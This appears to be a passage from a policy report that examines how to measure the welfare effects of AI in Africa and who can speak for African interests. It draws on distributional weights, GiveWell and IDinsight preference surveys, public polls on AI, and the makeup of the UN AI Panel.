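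### Does a wider gap between countries lower welfare?

AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries without making anyone worse off. Suppose the richer person gains $10,000 and the poorer one gains $20. The gap grows by $9,980, but both are better off, and the change is an improvement under all four rules. Someone who objects to this outcome must believe either that inequality is bad in itself or that it causes harm that the consumption figures don't measure.

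The claim that inequality is harmless is much weaker if rich and poor people compete for the same scarce goods. If the poorer person spends half of their $2,000 on food and newly rich buyers push up food prices by 4%, the same food costs $40 more, and the $20 gain becomes a $20 loss. Higher prices for land, energy and minerals could have the same effect, although people who own these resources would benefit. The argument that a growing world economy leaves nobody behind therefore depends on AI expanding the supply of what poor people buy.

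A wider gap can also change who makes decisions. A government whose economy shrinks relative to others has less to offer in trade talks and less to spend on experts who can check a foreign supplier's claims. These effects might not reduce consumption until years later, after the period the assessor is studying.

Whether AI lowers welfare also depends on the baseline. In the Stanford simulation, transformative AI need not leave sub-Saharan Africans worse off than in 2017, but it does leave them worse off than they would be in a future without it.

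### Health, autonomy and dependence

Consumption is only part of welfare. In a research agenda on the economics of transformative AI, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal also include health, happiness and a sense of meaning, and ask how economists should extend measures of social welfare to cope with advanced AI.

Economists often put a money value on health by estimating what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Richer people can pay more, so this method gives their deaths a higher value. In 1995, a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in developed countries at ten times those in developing ones. India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory", and governments rejected it. Bressler and Heal calculate that if the value of a death rises in proportion to income, one death in Belgium counts as much as 89 in the Democratic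 Republic of the Congo.

Distributional weights can remove this difference. If people value their own lives at 100 times their yearly consumption, the figures in the example are $5 million for the richer person and $200,000 for the poorer one. Multiplying the poorer person's figure by the weight of 25 also gives $5 million. American agencies get a similar result within their own country by assigning every death the same value, about $12 million in 2021, whatever the victim's income.

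Using the same monetary value of a life in every country can be a mistake when the same people pay for a policy and benefit from it. Bressler and Heal describe an aid agency that plans roads in the Congo using the German value of a life, which is 87 times the Congolese one. The agency would probably never build a road, because the cost of traffic deaths would outweigh the gains to Congolese incomes. A Malawian ministry deciding how much of its own budget to spend on making an AI diagnostic tool safer should likewise consider what else Malawians need. This reasoning doesn't justify a company in California using a low value for Malawian lives when it exposes Malawians to a risk for its own profit.

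Dependence on foreign systems is harder to value in money. Suppose a hospital in Lilongwe saves $100,000 a year by renting a diagnostic system from an American company. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the company withdraws it, and replacing it would cost $600,000, the expected annual loss is $60,000, which leaves an expected net saving of $40,000. This calculation covers the financial risk but not the loss of autonomy when the company, rather than the hospital, decides which diseases the system should recognise or what happens to patients' records.

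Bressler and Heal recommend reporting the number of deaths before putting a money value on them. An assessor could treat dependence the same way, for example by stating how many hospitals would have to stop a service if a foreign supplier withdrew. The people who use the hospitals should be the ones to say how much income they would give up to avoid that.

### The case against weights

Critics of distributional weights point out that nobody knows the right value of η. Stanton, who wants more attention to inequality, agrees that economics has no standard value. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that one person's satisfaction cannot be compared with another's, and much of the profession followed him. Researchers now estimate η from how people deal with risk, how they spread spending over their lives, and how happy they say they are at different incomes. Only the last method compares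 different people, and two people who both answer "seven out of ten" may not feel the same.

The disagreement matters in practice. The first version of RICE set η at 1 and the 2010 version set it at 1.5. In the worked example, the richer person would need to gain about $2,600 to make up for the poorer person's $100 loss if η is 1, and about $16,000 if it is 1.5. Simply adding up dollars doesn't avoid the choice, because it amounts to setting η at zero. That would mean $100 matters as much to a millionaire as to a market trader, which hardly anyone believes.

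Weights also magnify errors in the data. If the poorer person is a trader whose unrecorded sales bring their true consumption to $3,000, the weight at η = 1.5 is 68 instead of 125. Informal work makes such errors likely in much of Africa.

Many economists accept that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one but would leave redistribution to taxes and transfers. If an assessor gave the poorer person's dollars a weight of 25, they would approve a rule that costs the richer person $2,000 and gives the poorer person $100. Dropping the rule and sending the poorer person even $500 of that money would be far better. Defenders of dollar totals add that people who lose from one policy tend to gain from another, so everyone comes out ahead in the end.

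These arguments are stronger within a country than between countries. Bressler and Heal note that there is no supranational tax authority, so nobody will automatically compensate people in Niger for harm caused by American emissions. Nobody will automatically compensate call-centre workers in Nairobi who lose their jobs to an AI system in Europe either. Winners and losers are also unlikely to change places if the same few countries own most of the chips, models and companies. Governments differ on whether to use weights. Britain endorses them for policies with large effects on distribution, and Germany uses them to estimate climate damage, but in 2025 the United States withdrew the option of using them.

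Aid and mobile-money transfers do exist, though, so an assessor should check whether there is a cheaper way to help before approving a wasteful rule because of a high weight. The cheaper option counts only if somebody has committed the money. If the richer person in the example actually pays the $100, the poorer one is back at $2,000, the richer one has $50,900, and the result is a gain under every rule in the table.

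## Asking people in Africa what they value

Distributional weights apply to gains and losses in dollars, but many effects of AI are not measured in dollars. Someone has to decide how many families would need higher incomes to make up for one child's death, or how bad it is for a hospital to lose control of its records. Analysts usually take such values from studies in rich countries or from their own judgement, but they can also ask the people whose welfare they are assessing.

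In 2019 the charity evaluator GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation that works in Africa and Asia, to ask poor people in Ghana and Kenya how they would weigh different kinds of benefit. GiveWell directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*. To compare programmes, it gives each kind of benefit a "moral weight", measured against doubling one person's consumption for a year. Before the survey, its staff set the weights, although few knew at first hand how the recipients lived.

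### The survey in Ghana and Kenya

*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. Interviewers questioned 1,820 adults in two Kenyan counties, Kilifi and Migori, and two Ghanaian districts, Jirapa and Karaga. Community leaders ranked local households by wealth, and the researchers checked the ranking with a short poverty questionnaire. Four-fifths of the sample lived in villages, and average consumption was about $750 a year per person after adjusting for local prices. Because 44% could read and write (19% in Ghana), the interviewers explained risks with pictures.

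They first asked respondents to imagine a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine or vaccine that would cut this to 15. Respondents then named the most they would pay for it out of their own money, in instalments if they wished. The average was $393. If 1,000 people each paid that much, they would save five lives at about $78,600 each, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. Extrapolating from American data by a widely recommended method gives only about $14,000 for people this poor, though a cruder rule of 100 times income gives $76,000.

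In the second set of questions, respondents imagined choosing between two programmes for their community. For example, one would save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers raised the number of families in the second programme to see when respondents would switch to it. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that 54% switched at some point and 8% always chose the programme with more cash. The other 38% never accepted saving one fewer child, even for $10 million in transfers.

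On average, respondents valued a young child's life at about 91 transfers of $1,000. The national estimates were 15 in Kenya and 201 in Ghana, both too imprecise to rule out zero. They differ mainly because 52% of Ghanaian respondents refused every amount of cash, compared with 24% of Kenyans.

A third exercise compared lives at different ages. Respondents valued saving a person aged 19 to 40 at about a tenth of saving a child under five, and the estimate for people over 40 was negative. The negative estimate arose because many respondents chose the younger group every time, which the statistical model could not handle. Nobody argued in the interviews that older people's lives had negative value. When the same people said what they would pay for medicine, they valued a young child's safety at only 1.2 times their own.

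### What GiveWell did with the answers

The table shows how many one-year doublings of a person's consumption each source treats as equal to preventing one death. The 2020 figures are for deaths from malaria.

| Source | Child under 5 | Older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |
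| GiveWell after the survey | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 | 117 | 83 |

GiveWell's new weight for young children was a little over halfway from its staff's figure to the lower of the two survey figures. GiveWell attributed the direction of the change to both the survey and other arguments for giving health more weight, so it is hard to tell how much the respondents influenced it. The new weights had no major effect on GiveWell's funding that year.

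GiveWell (2020) kept the 2019 ratio between lives and income but changed how it weighted deaths at different ages. The new weights were based 60% on answers from about 70 of its largest donors, 10% on a staff member's earlier figures and 30% on the years of life lost at each age, which was included partly as a substitute for the African survey. The survey's age data were too erratic to use directly. Respondents seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than children of six or nine, and GiveWell wrote that it did not trust the results as a coherent and accurate picture of people's preferences.

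The survey's critics therefore have a point that Africans' answers had little direct influence on the age weights. In GiveWell's defence, the donors' answers followed much the same curve as years of life lost, so using one instead of the other would have changed little. The African respondents also kept some influence over the value of lives relative to income, which matters more. GiveWell (2025) now values saving a five-year-old at 134 and a forty-year-old at 86, and calls its approach unsatisfactory. The underlying weakness is that GiveWell decided how to use the answers after seeing them.

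Much of the dispute is about the people who refused every amount of cash. Taken literally, their answers imply that all funding should go to saving lives. GiveWell suspects that some wanted to appear virtuous, and the interviews showed that others doubted the cash would reach families or be well spent. But many appealed to the sanctity of life, which is a moral position rather than a misunderstanding.

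In 2025, IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* tested whether better questions would reduce the refusals. Interviewers in Kenya and India gave people time to think, had them repeat the question in their own words, and tried rewards designed to encourage honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of people still refused any amount of cash, close to the Kenyan figure six years earlier. The similar rates make simple confusion a less likely explanation, although a reluctance to seem callous could also have kept them steady.

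How much an assessor should defer to such answers also depends on what welfare is. If people are better off when they get what they want, their preferences largely determine what is good for them. If welfare consists of things like health, whether or not people value them, a survey is only evidence, and an assessor could overrule it.

### Choosing a method by cost

Existing surveys are the cheapest source of evidence on what people value. Afrobarometer, a pan-African research network, interviews random samples of adults face to face, in the language each person chooses. Afrobarometer's *Tunisians divided on trade wary of Western influence* (2026) gives a typical sample as 1,200 people, with a margin of error of three percentage points. *What Africans Want* (Lekalake, Ntodwa and Azaglo, 2026) reports that across 38 countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025, 38% of people named health among the three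 problems their government should tackle first, and 33% named unemployment. It also reports that 59% wanted government to be accountable to citizens even if this slowed decisions down.

An assessor can use these answers to decide what to include, such as accountability, which is missing from every economic model described earlier. But an assessor cannot learn from them how many jobs people would give up for a clinic. The answers also reveal little about AI, which is not among the new themes Afrobarometer announced for its 2026–2027 round.

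Choice experiments do measure such trade-offs, but only the ones researchers ask about. GiveWell's *Beneficiary Preferences Survey* puts the cost of the 2019 study at about $474,000, which is $260 per respondent. The study's results describe poor households in four districts, not Ghana or Kenya as a whole. Researchers also have to test each new trade-off. When IDinsight offered cash in place of access to family planning, nearly everyone refused any amount.

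A citizens' assembly costs the most per person. The organisers select people by lottery, pay for their travel, lodging and lost earnings, and give them several days to question experts and discuss a problem. In 2006 about 45 farmers in Sikasso, Mali's cotton region, deliberated this way on genetically modified crops and recommended against them. In Tanzania in 2015, researchers surveyed about 2,000 people on how to use the country's natural gas and invited about 400 of them, chosen at random, to discuss it for two days, to compare those who deliberated with those who did not.

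An assembly suits transformative AI, which few people anywhere have had reason to think about, because it can show what ordinary people conclude once they understand a choice, and why. It doesn't measure what the wider public thinks now, and a group of 45 is too small for a precise estimate. The organisers' choice of experts can also influence the result. Whether the members are authorised to speak for anyone else is a separate question.

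### What polls show about AI

The best polls find that many Africans have never heard of AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports national face-to-face surveys by the Pew Research Center in early 2025, in which 49% of adults in Kenya, 34% in South Africa and 32% in Nigeria had heard or read nothing about AI. *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (The Conversation, 2025) describes a separate national survey of over 3,000 South Africans that put the figure at 37%.

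People who have not heard of AI still answer questions about it. In the Pew survey, 91% of Kenyans said whether the spread of AI made them more concerned, more excited or equally both. At least 40% of Kenyan adults must therefore have given an opinion on a technology they had heard nothing about before the interview. Such answers may reflect a general attitude to new things, so assessors should not read them as judgements on AI. The South African survey gave respondents more room to express doubt, and 40% had no clear view on whether AI's effect on society was good or bad.

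Other polls give a very different impression. A report by Google and the polling company Ipsos found that 70% of South African adults had used an AI chatbot, according to iAfrica. That is three times Microsoft's estimate of current use, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that, not long ago, over a third of the country's adults had never heard of AI. The sample probably explains the difference, since Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI* describes an earlier survey in Google's series as covering people who are online. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports on an FII Institute poll in which 92% of respondents in Nigeria and Ghana said that AI mattered in their daily lives. If Pew is right about Nigeria, that figure cannot be true of the country's whole adult population.

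An assessor who wants to know about users can still learn from a survey of connected people. allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026) describes a survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35, mostly in eight African countries, India and Nepal. Two-thirds used AI every day, a far higher share than in the general population. In every African country except Nigeria, over half said that the cost of data limited their use. Daily users worried more than others about who owns their data and about the power of AI companies, which suggests that concern may grow as use spreads.

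Who writes the questions also affects what a poll can find. *How Africans Are Embracing AI*, a survey of 1,261 people by the website Africa.com, was inspired by a Pew study of Americans. Borrowed questions allow comparison with the United States, but they leave out whatever Americans had no reason to mention. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the South African questions came from the Global Center on AI Governance and South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council, with British and Canadian funding. Some of these questions let people answer in their own words. Respondents raised scams, children's exposure to harmful content, and unsupervised care by AI, none of which a scale from concerned to excited would capture.

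### African respondents in AI value datasets

AI researchers also collect people's views on how AI systems should behave. The best-known collection is PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It records what 1,500 people wanted from chatbots and how they rated replies from 21 models. Roughly 120 of the participants (8%) lived in Africa, less than half the continent's share of the world's population. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. At the time, it had few African members outside South Africa. Nearly all the conversations were in English.

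PRISM can therefore show how some English-speaking Africans with internet access disagree with other users. Giving their answers more weight would correct Africa's share of the total, but it would not add answers from people who did not take part, such as Malawian farmers.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, has run online discussions called Global Dialogues since 2024. In a typical round, about 1,000 people in some 70 countries answer questions about AI and vote on one another's responses. If Africans took part in proportion to their population, a round would include about 190 of them, an average of fewer than four per African country. A sample of that size is enough to detect a large difference between continents, but far too small to describe opinion in a single country such as Kenya. Because people join online, the Africans left out are mostly the rural poor.

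In 2024, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions about AI agents with about 900 people in five countries, including Nigeria and South Africa. Because the discussions covered so few countries, each national group was large enough to analyse separately, but people without a good internet connection could not take part.

### Hypothetical answers, translation and low expectations

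Face-to-face interviews reach people whom online panels miss, but the answers can still mislead. In the 2019 survey, respondents who first heard about a medicine that would save 5 people in 1,000 offered to pay $452 on average. Those who first heard about one that would save 10 offered $668, only 48% more for twice the protection. In IDinsight's small pilots, respondents offered only twice as much for 30 times the protection, which makes the estimated value of a life 15 times lower when the researchers describe the more effective product. Only about a third of respondents knew that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000. People with more schooling make similar mistakes, so the problem lies in the method as well as the sample.

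People's actual behaviour does not show conclusively what they value. GiveWell points out that people in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine, which suggests they value health less than they claim. But they may also pay little because they doubt that the medicine works or don't have the cash that week.

Translation problems appeared before the main survey began. The researchers wanted to test whether people would pay different amounts for a medicine and a vaccine, but the two Ghanaian languages they used did not distinguish the words clearly enough, so they ran the comparison only in Kenya. Terms such as "artificial intelligence" will be even harder to translate. Having AI translate the questionnaire is risky. A Ugandan in the youth survey complained that AI "barely knows the spellings, grammar" of Luganda.

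The economist Amartya Sen warned that people who have been poor for a long time often lower their hopes to match what they can get. Someone who has never had a reliable clinic might therefore accept very little money to go without one. In the 2019 survey, poorer households offered less for the same protection, but this alone does not prove Sen's point, because they had less to spend. A better test would compare similar people who have and have not used a good clinic. If those who have used one ask for much more money to go without it, the others' answers probably reflect a lack of experience.

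### A design for one question

The Lilongwe hospital in the earlier example has an expected net saving of $40,000 a year from renting an American company's diagnostic system. Suppose AI had advanced so far that the system did most of the hospital's diagnosis, and an assessor wanted to know how much the people who use the hospital value control over it.

Interviewers would describe two equally accurate and reliable systems. With the first, the company decides which diseases to look for and keeps the patients' records, and every household in the area receives a yearly payment. With the second, a local committee decides and the records stay in the hospital, but nobody is paid. The interviewers would offer payments in kwacha worth $1 to $50 and accept "no amount" as an answer. Half of the respondents would hear the amounts in rising order and half in falling order, a precaution missing from the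 2019 survey.

The sample would be 1,200 adults from randomly chosen households in the city and the surrounding villages. Interviewers would visit them at home and speak Chichewa, Chiyao or Chitumbuka. For each language, one translator would produce the questionnaire and another would translate it back into English without seeing the original. About 20 people per language would then explain the questions in their own words. At IDinsight's cost per respondent, the survey would cost about $312,000. The assessor could also invite 100 randomly chosen respondents to discuss the choice for two days and answer again.

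Before the first interview, the assessor would publish the questionnaire and these rules:

- The main result is the median, the payment at which half of the respondents would accept the company's control. A refusal counts as higher than any payment offered.
- People who prefer an option that is worse in every way have probably misunderstood, so the main result excludes them. The assessor also publishes the result with them included.
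- If the median is higher than the hospital's saving per household, the assessment reports that most users would rather keep control.
- If half or more refuse every payment, the assessment puts no price on control and reports the refusals next to the saving.
- If the median after the discussion is more than double the survey's figure, or less than half of it, the assessment reports both.

If the hospital serves 20,000 households, its saving comes to $2 a year for each. A median of $5 would mean the saving could not buy most users' consent, while a median of $1 would support renting the system. The median also keeps a minority of refusals from deciding the result, as they could with an average. If refusals were as common as in the 2019 survey, the rules would produce a price in Kenya, where 24% turned down every amount, but not in Ghana, where 52% did.

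## Choosing who speaks for African interests

An assessor could ask 1,200 people in and around Lilongwe about one choice, but not about every choice in an assessment, and negotiators at the United Nations rarely have time to poll anyone. For most decisions, somebody has to speak for people who are absent. Organisers often decide who that is simply by sending an invitation.

### What makes someone a representative

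In 1967, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* reviews along with the debate that followed. A representative may resemble a group by sharing its background or experience. The group may authorise someone to speak for it, for example in an election, or hold them accountable by demanding explanations afterwards or removing them. A representative may also act in the group's interest, whether or not the group chose them. Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them.

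Suppose a foundation in London asks a Kenyan computer scientist to review its study of AI and jobs. She may argue well for Nairobi's call-centre workers, who share her nationality, but they did not choose her and cannot replace her. Kenya's minister for the digital economy has a better claim to speak for them, because the minister's authority comes from an elected president and parliament, but might still side with a foreign investor against them.

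Pitkin distrusted choosing representatives for their resemblance to the people they represent, because representatives can be held accountable only for what they do. Anne Phillips replied that members of excluded groups notice interests that everyone else has left off the agenda. The mostly African team that challenged the companies' harm thresholds is an example. Jane Mansbridge takes a middle position, arguing that resemblance matters most when a group has reason for mistrust or has not yet worked out what it wants. AI is such a case, because people who have never heard of it can hardly instruct a delegate on it.

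Choosing representatives who resemble a group can also leave some of its members unrepresented. Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay ones. An engineer from Nairobi could likewise take the "African" seat on a committee and never mention farmers in Malawi.

Accountability is harder to arrange across borders because no African electorate can vote out an international expert. Mansbridge points out that accountability can also mean that representatives explain what they did and why. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list other ways to restrain people in international positions, including courts, peer criticism, reputational damage and the withdrawal of funds.

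The philosopher Wendy Salkin uses the term "informal representative" for someone whom an audience treats as speaking for a group that never selected them. An invitation can be enough to give someone this role, even if they don't want it. If the London foundation introduces its reviewer as "the African perspective", it has made her a representative without asking anyone else in Africa, and perhaps without asking her.

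### Do people have a right to a say in whatever affects them?

According to a maxim of Roman law, what affects everyone needs everyone's approval. Political theorists call the modern version the all-affected principle. It requires more than standing, which does not include a right to be consulted. Under this principle, call-centre workers in Nairobi could claim some influence over a European decision that put them out of work.

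Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* defends the all-affected principle against three objections. The first is that it leads to absurdity. Robert Goodin has argued that if everyone affected by a decision could vote on it, everyone would vote on nearly everything. The second is that it overrides other values. In an example from Robert Nozick, several suitors care deeply about whom a person marries, but that doesn't entitle them to a vote on the marriage. The third is that very large constituencies would weaken the ties between citizens and make each person's voice negligible.

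Warren answers by narrowing the principle to people's essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. The more a decision affects those interests, the stronger a person's claim to a say in it. People can have that say through legal standing, protest, public argument and advocacy groups as well as through a vote. The suitors' claim then fails because it would override the most basic interest at stake, that of the person they want to marry.

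This makes the principle workable, but someone still has to judge which interests are essential. An AI company might call the loss of a call-centre job a normal market risk, while a worker who supports six relatives on the wage would call the job essential.

A rival view gives a say only to people whom a state can coerce through its laws. Under this view, a developer in Lagos who sells AI in Europe would have a claim because she must obey the AI Act, but the call-centre workers would not. Warren objects that this view ignores most of the ways countries now affect one another. Others reject the all-affected principle altogether. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* considers five reasons why being affected might create a right to take part (protecting interests, self-government, welfare, equal relations and fairness) and finds that none works.

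An organiser can justify inviting African participants without resolving this dispute, because they know things that the assessor doesn't. But if their knowledge is the only reason for inviting them, they are informants, and the organiser may stop listening once they have shared it. They would be entitled to influence the decision only if they had a right to a say in it.

### The candidates

| Candidate | Who chooses them | Who can remove or stop paying them |
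|---|---|---|
| Government delegates | Ministers, and voters indirectly where elections are fair | Ministers |
| African Union officials | Member governments | Member governments |
| Experts serving in a personal capacity | The body that appoints them | That body, or their employer |
| Civil society groups | Founders, boards or members | Boards, members and donors |
| Workers' organisations | Their members | Their members |
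| Africans abroad | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |

Governments can commit a country to a treaty and spend public money to carry it out, which no other candidate can do. The African Union can add the backing of its 55 member states, but only once they agree, and their common position tends to obscure the differences between countries like Kenya and Malawi. A Ugandan who opposes the government can reach the AU's decision-makers only through that government.

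Civil society groups can raise issues that officials would rather not discuss, but donors usually have more control over these groups than the public does. The Global Center on AI Governance, one of the continent's main research groups in this field, runs an AI safety project with the University of Cape Town on a multi-year grant that Canadian and British aid programmes support. The donors could end the project, a power the African public doesn't have, though the grant doesn't show that donors dictate the project's conclusions.

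Workers' organisations often have the clearest mandate, since members can elect their leaders. The University of Sheffield's *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation* describes the demands of Kauna Malgwi from African Content Moderators, whose members screen disturbing material for technology companies. Malgwi wants AI developers to have a duty of care and pass a "no-human-was-harmed" test, and she wants companies to scrap non-disclosure agreements. Until they do, an assessor who interviews a moderator may hear only what the employer permits. Moderators are a tiny part of the workforce, but traders' associations and farmers' cooperatives could speak for some of the informal workers who make up most of it.

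Africans abroad often have research posts, contacts in Brussels or Washington, and freedom to criticise their home governments. Salkin accepts outside representatives where speaking up would expose members of the group to serious harm, and emigrants can speak for relatives and colleagues who stayed. But emigrants who help regulate an AI system in a Malawian hospital will not use that hospital themselves. A Nigerian engineer in California may also work for the company under discussion and own shares in it.

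### Counting Africans on the UN AI Panel

Eight of the 40 members of the UN AI Panel are nationals of African countries. The table is based on the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

| Member | Nationality | Workplace | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft, Kenya | Applied AI |
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg | Computing; co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso |
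| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University, United States | AI for the natural sciences |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | CoastGIS (location not given) | AI; advises governments |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zürich, Switzerland | Data visualisation |
| Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | University of Pretoria | Data science |
| Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende | Uganda | Makerere University, Uganda | AI research |
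| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie University, Canada | Human-centred computing |

Africa's eight members make up 20% of the Panel, slightly more than the continent's share of the world's population, which would give it seven or eight seats. Population probably had little to do with this, because the UN sought geographical balance and allowed at most two members of any one nationality. India, with about as many people as all of Africa, has one member. If seats were allocated by the number of UN member states, Africa would have 11.

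Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* that people's votes should instead count in proportion to how much a decision affects them. By that standard, Africans might deserve more than a fifth of the seats if AI threatens their economies more than other economies, or fewer if its effects reach them slowly. Nobody can calculate those stakes in advance, because estimating them is part of the Panel's job.

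The share is lower when counted by workplace, since only three of the eight (Tadesse, Marivate and Nakatumba-Nabende), or 7.5% of the Panel, clearly have their main post in Africa. It would rise to 12.5% if we added Bissyandé, who also leads research in Burkina Faso, and assumed that Dramé works in Africa. Only two members work mainly for African universities, since Tadesse works for Microsoft. Nationality is also ambiguous. IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN's new expert panel*, an announcement by Canada's development research agency, counts Orji as one of two Canadians on the Panel.

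None of the African members' biographies mentions economics or the measurement of welfare. The gap extends across the Panel. A count by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering, with two physicists and one member each from philosophy, environmental sciences, psychology, English, law and medicine. Leslie Teo of Singapore, a former chief economist of the investment fund GIC, is the closest the Panel has to an economist. Short biographies can leave out relevant work, and the Panel may consult outsiders, but it would be unsafe to assume that an African member will spot a misleading distributional weight or a missing labour survey.

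The eight also have no mandate to speak for Africa, since the United Nations says that members serve in their personal capacity. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, mainly for expertise, and the General Assembly appointed the final 40 for three years. African governments could nominate candidates and vote on the list, but they cannot instruct the members. The count therefore gives some idea of whose experience the Panel can draw on, but not of how often that experience changes its conclusions.

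Some members have nevertheless described a wider role. Bissyandé promised to bring "the realities and aspirations of our communities" to the Panel, in remarks that IDRC published. Nakatumba-Nabende spoke of bringing scientific evidence from the Global South, which is closer to the job the UN gave them. iAfrikan's *The Quiet Rise of African Intelligence* treated the eight appointments as recognition of the continent's researchers, which readers could easily mistake for a sign that the appointees represent the continent.

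Making the members answer to African governments would be a poor remedy. Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible assessments, even though governments need assessments that fit political realities. Leaving the scientists independent and finding African representatives elsewhere would be better. Reserving posts for developing countries does not guarantee an African voice. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires one of the Panel's two co-chairs to come from a developing country, and the post went to Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

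### What African governments emphasise

Governments have the strongest formal claim to speak for Africans, so what they say about AI matters. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements made between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union (AU). They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the AU. They graded each country's documents by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, and also graded the strategies for institutional detail.

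All fourteen strategies received the top grade for prioritizing development, as did every set of speeches except Morocco's. Attention to safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | In strategies | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
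| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

When governments did discuss risks, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. They found very little about "structural" ones, such as a few companies or states using AI to concentrate power, the erosion of democratic oversight, or advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

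One explanation is limited resources. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation and surveillance are already causing harm, and that countries will find it hard to reverse their choices about infrastructure and standards. They add that large technology firms help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. A data breach also has identifiable victims and falls under existing law, whereas there is no obvious bill a minister could introduce to prevent the concentration of power.

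The study measures what governments say in public, not what they do or fear. Each grade for speeches rests on about three texts on average, since the sample has 35 documents from eleven sources. It covers only occasions when AI was the main subject, and language barriers excluded some material. Audience may matter a great deal, since a president at an investment summit has good reason to talk about growth. Ethiopia's grade falls from medium-high in its strategy to low in its speeches. Iluobe and Selvan don't report checking whether a second reader would assign the same grades. They also did not grade American or European documents for comparison, though they say that optimism about AI is not uniquely African.

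Whether structural risks are nearly absent also depends on how they are defined. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which sound like concentrated power, and the African Union's strategy lists structural risks such as unequal access to AI. The finding is better supported for loss of human control over advanced systems than for foreign economic dominance.

### When governments and safety researchers disagree

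African safety researchers have a different list of concerns. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) describes a seminar at which Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance covered scams, biased systems and the loss of outsourcing jobs, much as a ministry might. But he also named governments as a source of danger, citing facial-recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and police profiling of activists in Uganda. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the center warned that present conditions could lead AI to benefit a few powerful states and other actors.

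The case for deferring to governments is that they have to choose whether to fund clinics, power lines or AI regulators, and voters can punish them for choosing badly. Their emphasis on development also resembles the public's priorities, since health and unemployment rank near the top of people's concerns in polls. Safety researchers don't answer to voters, many depend on foreign grants, and colleagues abroad may influence what they consider urgent.

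Researchers, however, have spent more time on the evidence than governments have, and have less reason to please investors. Voters cannot punish a government for ignoring a danger they have never heard of. Polls do not support governments on every point either, since most people surveyed by Afrobarometer put accountability ahead of speed.

Neither governments nor researchers should prevail on every question. The existence and size of a danger are matters of evidence, so a minister's view of them deserves no extra weight. How much growth a country should give up to reduce the danger is a political choice, and an elected government has a better claim to make it than a researcher does. Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to rent a diagnostic system from one foreign supplier. Researchers could estimate the chance that the supplier withdraws it, and the ministry could decide whether the saving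 justifies the risk. If the system also lets the police search patients' records, the government has a conflict of interest, and the patients need somebody else to speak for them.

The same reasoning applies to concentrated power. A minister who is courting a cloud company may keep quiet about dependence on it, so silence in official speeches is weak evidence that the public doesn't care. An organiser could ask the ministry privately and also ask others.

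### Governments that repress their critics

Elections give a government little authority to speak for its citizens if it silences its opponents. CIPESA, a digital rights group based in Uganda, reports that the country's journalists face internet shutdowns, targeted surveillance, hacked accounts and online harassment, especially around elections and protests. If a Ugandan official tells a UN meeting that citizens support the government's AI policy, the official may be right, but citizens who disagree have had good reason to keep quiet.

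Such governments run the hospitals and schools that will use AI, and if they were excluded, their citizens would lose whatever benefits an agreement brought. People would also ask why American and European organisers get to decide which African governments are legitimate. It is better to let such a government speak for itself but not choose who else attends.

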